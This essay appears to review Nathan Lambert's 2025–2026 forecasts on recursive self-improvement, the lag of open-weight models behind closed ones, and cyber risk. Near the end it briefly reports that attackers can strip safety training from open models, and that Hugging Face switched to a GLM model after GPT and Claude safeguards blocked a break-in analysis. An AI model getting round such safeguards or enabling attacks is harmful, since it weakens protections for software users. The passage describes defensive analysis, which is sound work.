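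The last source of friction is that the people who run AI companies decide which projects get computing power. Lambert thought they would let AI systems handle small optimisations costing less than $1 million a day, but were unlikely to give them billions of dollars' worth of computing for experiments without human involvement.

Lambert concluded that progress would look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect. He still expected 2026 to "feel like a huge step", and thought AI might pass a common threshold for artificial general intelligence, replacing most remote workers, without any take-off.

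Amdahl's law supports this argument less than it seems to. It limits the speedup, but research that went ten times faster would still transform the field. The limit would also rise from tenfold to a hundredfold if AI learned to choose experiments well enough to raise p from 90% to 99%. The argument therefore depends on whether AI can acquire the judgement of a good researcher. AutoML is a poor guide to that because it searched for designs with techniques far narrower than a coding agent, which can write and run new programs.

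### What happened in 2026

Indices such as Epoch AI's and Artificial Analysis's can't easily settle whether progress in 2026 was linear. Their scales are constructed, so a straight line on one doesn't prove that abilities are growing linearly. Lambert has called such indices both "incredibly useful" and "massively flawed".

Lambert's doubts about automated research have some support. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch's David Owen answered no, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. But AI can speed up research a good deal without taking it over.

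In September, Lambert debated the subject with Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads Epoch's insights team and leans slightly more towards fast scenarios, in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (Lambert, 2026). Denain thought the most striking public evidence was OpenAI's figure showing that its researchers' spending on Codex, the company's coding agent, was doubling every month, though he suspected that some of the growth came from researchers moving over from ChatGPT. He didn't think the published evidence pointed to an explosion within six months, but he thought it was enough to make the feedback loop worth tracking. Neither of them could see the labs' internal data, and Lambert wondered how much of the alarm at the labs came from private results and how much from their culture.

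Lambert's August 2025 forecast has so far been more accurate in calling progress "consistent" than in calling it "slow". Companies have kept finding ways forward, as he predicted, but by March 2026 he wrote in Interconnects that he expected "a year (or more) of rapid progress" at the frontier. The forecast covers "the next few years", which are not over yet.

Lambert has kept his conclusion while conceding more about the speed of AI research. On 19 September, *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026) repeated the same sources of friction. He granted that experiments might soon run ten times faster, but not that AI would speed up forming hypotheses and intuitions to the same degree. He also admitted that he had underestimated how much labs could accelerate in the short term by running thousands of agents. But he now saw more friction in the politics of resources, which he called "a major factor"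 after writing in March that it "isn't a substantial friction". He said that foundational, imaginative breakthroughs by AI would change his mind, though he didn't specify what would count as one.

Three weeks later, in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert put dates on some of his concessions. He expected models to become superhuman at engineering for large clusters of AI chips within a few years. He also found it reasonable to predict that AI would automate pretraining research in two to three years, at least the choice of designs and data for the current kind of model. He had written in March that AI would take over basic model research, but had given no date. He still doubted that any of this would make the models "dramatically different in nature". He and Brand returned to the subject in *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026), released on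 2 December with "2027 RSI Predictions" in its title. They discussed it for more than eleven minutes under the heading "Frontier evals, PostTrainBench, and RSI limits". PostTrainBench tests how well AI agents can post-train other models, and Lambert had warned in March that progress on it would soon become misleading.

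## The forecasts for 2026 and their results so far

Brand and Lambert's predictions for 2026 are behind the paywall, but the two reviewed them in late July in Lambert's *Open models recap*, an episode of the newsletter's podcast. They had predicted that open models would stay within a few months of closed ones and pass two trillion parameters, and that the trends of 2025 would otherwise continue. The transcript sometimes attributes one host's words to the other, so it is safest to credit both with the predictions.

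The forecast about size came true. Reuters' *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026) reports that on 17 July Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the company called the world's largest open-weight system. Moonshot held the weights back at first, but Lambert lists K3 among the open-weight releases of July. Kimi K2, from 2025, had about one trillion parameters, so the forecast wasn't trivial. In July the hosts said that an open model of five or ten trillion parameters in 2026 would surprise them. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has about three trillion.

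The forecast about trends is too vague to score, and the one about the gap is only slightly less vague. Brand joked that they were safe because they hadn't said whether they meant a gap of three, six or nine months. That forecast would probably have failed only if open models had fallen about a year behind.

### Why Lambert expected closed labs to pull ahead

Writing alone, Lambert was more pessimistic. In February, in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) put the gap between open and closed models at about six months and thought a lag of six to nine months was by far the most likely outcome. In March, Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* said the gap had historically ranged from 6 to 18 months and was "more likely to grow than shrink". Later that spring, Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) repeated that American closed labs would clearly pull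 ahead, though Lambert admitted it was surprising that they hadn't already.

Part of Lambert's case was that closed labs have more money, and therefore far more computing power for training and research. He thought that progress through many small gains favours large organisations. He also thought closed models were more robust than open models with similar test scores, which matters most for an assistant that keeps being given new kinds of problems.

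His other main reason was that closed labs can learn from their own products. People use Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex for real work, and the labs can train on similar tasks, perhaps directly on users' feedback. A company that gives away its weights sees much less of this use, because many of its users run the model elsewhere. Lambert expected the gap to open up in fields such as law and healthcare, where the useful data isn't on the public web. He expected open models to stay close in coding, since anyone can collect code from GitHub and check automatically whether a program works.

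The point about robustness is plausible but hard to test. If the advantage doesn't appear in benchmarks, equal benchmark scores can't count against it.

### What changed by July

After Kimi K3 appeared, Lambert said on the podcast that he had expected the gap to grow and that "it seems like it's going the opposite direction". He had started to think that Chinese labs got more out of their capital. In his hypothetical example, if a new generation of models cost Anthropic $10 billion and Moonshot $4 billion, the difference in budgets would matter much less. He didn't know why Chinese labs might be more efficient, but suggested lower pay, subsidies or better-trained researchers as possible reasons. A Moonshot engineer had told him that it helps to be catching up rather than pushing the frontier. If that is the main reason, the saving would shrink as Moonshot got closer to the lead.

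The hosts also thought Chinese labs had many more chips than a year earlier, including smuggled Nvidia chips, chips located in countries such as Malaysia, and Chinese-made chips. Brand added that these labs have few customers, which leaves more chips for training. They can lose that advantage quickly if a model becomes popular. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity.

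Many American critics credit distillation instead. Lambert and Brand agreed that Chinese labs use it, but thought it explained less of their models' ability than it once did. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning recorded from Claude or GPT gives a new model a useful start, and is also why some open models identify themselves as Claude. But most of a model's ability now comes from the reinforcement learning that follows.

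Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, had argued that reinforcement learning makes distillation more important, because a strong closed model can grade the new model's attempts at each task. Lambert objected that a large training run involves tens of millions of attempts. At a dollar each, grading 30 million would cost $30 million, and the closed models might also be too slow. This is a good argument against having a closed model grade every attempt, but a lab could have it grade a sample and train a cheaper grader on the results.

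Lambert also pointed out that researchers trying to improve open reasoning datasets have not found that the strongest model makes the best teacher. If distillation were enough, other labs could catch up simply by training on the outputs of Kimi or Zhipu's GLM models. Neither argument establishes how much the leading Chinese labs gain from distillation, and Brand doubted that any lab would publish an experiment measuring this, since it would have to reveal how it got the data. Anthropic and OpenAI published posts about defending against distillation in October and November. Such defenses may test Lambert's bet from the spring that changes of this kind wouldn't decide the balance.

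### Measuring the gap with Amazon's Ergo

Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, on 1 December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated its lag on the Progress Index, a scale Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. Ergo scores 323. The first publicly available closed model to score at least that much was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released 175 days before Ergo.

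Lambert also arrived at six months, but he named GPT-5.5 as the closed model that Ergo had overtaken. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, so counting from there gives 222 days, or more than seven months. GPT-5.5 is the last leading model that Ergo beats, so this count measures something slightly different from one that starts with the first leading model Ergo doesn't beat.

The lag also grows each day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. Moonshot had announced the model about two weeks before publishing the weights, as Brand told Lambert in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026). The initial lag would have been about 50 days if counted from the announcement.

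Epoch AI averages the gap over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. They recalculated the scores many times from resampled test results and treated the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these runs. This method produced the four-month average. When they required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average rose to six months.

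Lambert's latest range for Chinese models, four to six months, matches Epoch's two answers. His range for American models before Ergo was eight to nine months. The range he gave in March, 6 to 18 months, looks too long for general benchmarks, since Epoch's average for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

### Why the measures disagree

The lag of open-weight models varies widely by subject. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cybersecurity than Epoch had found in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

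*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an August SemiAnalysis study by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era. Open models took 8.5 months to catch OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the current era of AI agents, they took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to pass GPT-5.2. The researchers conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, but this trend is based on three eras whose starting points they chose, and the six months for GPT-5.2 is more than half of 8.5.

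Kimi K2.6 overtook Opus 4.5 in April, but Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so passing the first model of an era didn't mean reaching the frontier. Kimi K3 scored above Claude Fable 5 on the study's composite, yet Cloutier and colleagues wrote that SemiAnalysis still preferred Fable for everyday work. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better products and largely to the limits of benchmarks, which partly supports Lambert's point about robustness. Brand helped choose and run the tests, so the study isn't fully independent of the newsletter.

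Open models look worst on the October index, where eight closed models beat Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the best open model trailed the leader by three points on the old version of the index and by 12 on the new one, where it scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Kimi's weights weren't out yet, and the best models that people could already download scored 32. Tests with private questions or answers, which are harder for developers to train towards, now make up 60% of the index.

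Kimi's results varied widely by subject. It scored 34% on scientific research tasks, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, it scored 67%, the highest of any model. This is close to Lambert's forecasts from February and March that open models would keep up in coding and fall behind elsewhere. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, objected that outsiders can't check private tests for errors. He also argued that open models will be valued for cheap, specialised work rather than frontier science.

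| Measure | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day its weights came out | 64 days |
| Progress Index | Ergo on the day its weights came out | 175 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | best open model, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Epoch's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| SemiAnalysis composite | time taken to pass Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 4.8 and 6 months |
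| Intelligence Index v5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro against the leader, October 2026 | 12 points |

Nobody can convert the 12 points directly into months, because the conversion depends on how fast the closed models have been improving. All these figures also leave out closed labs' unreleased models. Cloutier and colleagues considered whether Anthropic might have finished training Mythos, an earlier and more restricted model, 114 days before it released Fable. If so, and if Mythos was already at Fable's level, Ergo was more than nine months behind Anthropic's private work.

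The December forecast has been accurate so far on the general measures that give the lag in months. Lambert's spring forecast that closed labs would pull away has a more mixed record. Epoch's average lag rose from three months to four, but on the Progress Index Moonshot's lag at release fell from 95 days for K3 to 64 for K3.1 Pro, so closed labs are not clearly pulling away over time. The large differences outside coding do support his reasons for expecting them to. In October he predicted that the next big GLM or Kimi models would make substantial progress on the new index within two to three months, which puts the deadline between late December and late January.

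### An American company in the top group

In July the hosts also redid their December tier list. They kept Moonshot at the frontier, moved Zhipu up to join it, and moved DeepSeek and Qwen down to the close competitors, where MiniMax stayed. The top five companies were still all Chinese. Lambert guessed that an American company would join them as a sixth if the hosts redid the list in late November. He thought the most likely candidates were Nvidia and two start-ups, Thinking Machines and Reflection.

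Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Small on 5 November. Lambert called it the best Western open-weight model in a while, but still far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 1 December, a company he hadn't named, which had shut its AGI lab in July, released Ergo. Ergo scores about 38 on the new Artificial Analysis index, below Kimi but above GLM-5.3, Zhipu's best released model when the index launched. Lambert considered Ergo the first American open-weight model to lag by about as much as Chinese models do.

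Strictly, the guess was wrong, since by late November no American model had reached the level he had in mind. But it came close, much closer than the December tiers suggested. Brand's own guess, that MiniMax would surprise people with a model of more than a trillion parameters, covers the period through the end of the year.

### Funding and adoption

In the spring, Lambert expected Chinese open-weight labs to have funding difficulties "as soon as later this year", with effects on their models three to nine months afterwards. The evidence so far is thin. *Kimi K3发布后，最慌的不是英伟达*, an article from the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, reported that Zhipu's shares fell 28.49% and MiniMax's 15.62% on the day Moonshot unveiled K3. Zhipu's fell another 19.56% on the next trading day. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, but these falls followed a rival's success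 and don't show that either company ran short of cash. Moonshot itself had too many customers that week. The forecast is unconfirmed, but it could still come true after this year because "as soon as" sets only the earliest date.

Lambert also expects the United States to start slowly regaining ground in the adoption of open models in early 2027. That date hasn't arrived, and the signs so far are mixed. In July he said that Google's Gemma models were matching Qwen's in adoption, and Ergo gives American companies a stronger domestic option. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, and Lambert expected much of the company's generous funding for open models to end. Better models may also be slow to affect usage because many companies, as Lambert noted in February, set up an open model once and never replace it.

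### Lambert's second look at cyber risk

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April and warned that if such capabilities spread, the fallout for economies and public safety "could be severe". In the autumn Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos with open weights. He thought GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and people had been able to download it for over a month with little public evidence of harm.

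A wave of serious software vulnerabilities, which people called "Black October", followed. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) revisited the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He quoted the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states, and Zvi, who had predicted chaos. Lambert still found Wiblin's warning exaggerated, but thought Zvi's was more reasonable. He largely stood by his own view, but admitted that he was nervous about it, wasn't a security expert and should have said what "fine" meant. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it maintains software.

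GLM-5.3 may be a poor stand-in for Mythos. Barry estimates that it matches the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Those models date from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos, if the gap is counted from GLM-5.3's release in August, or from March or April if it is counted from Barry's article in October. A month or two without a disaster is also weak evidence, since attackers need time to adopt new tools. The day before Lambert's post, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. Lambert replied that finding a way in is only one step of a real attack.

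The best argument for his position is that defenders need these models too. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. Saxe concedes that attackers can strip the safety training from an open model and adapt it for their own purposes. On the July podcast, Brand said that Hugging Face had tried to analyse an attempted break-in with GPT and Claude, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used a GLM model instead.

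Two weeks after his second look, Lambert wrote, without giving a date, that a major hack driven by a popular Chinese open-weight model was "a matter of when, not if".
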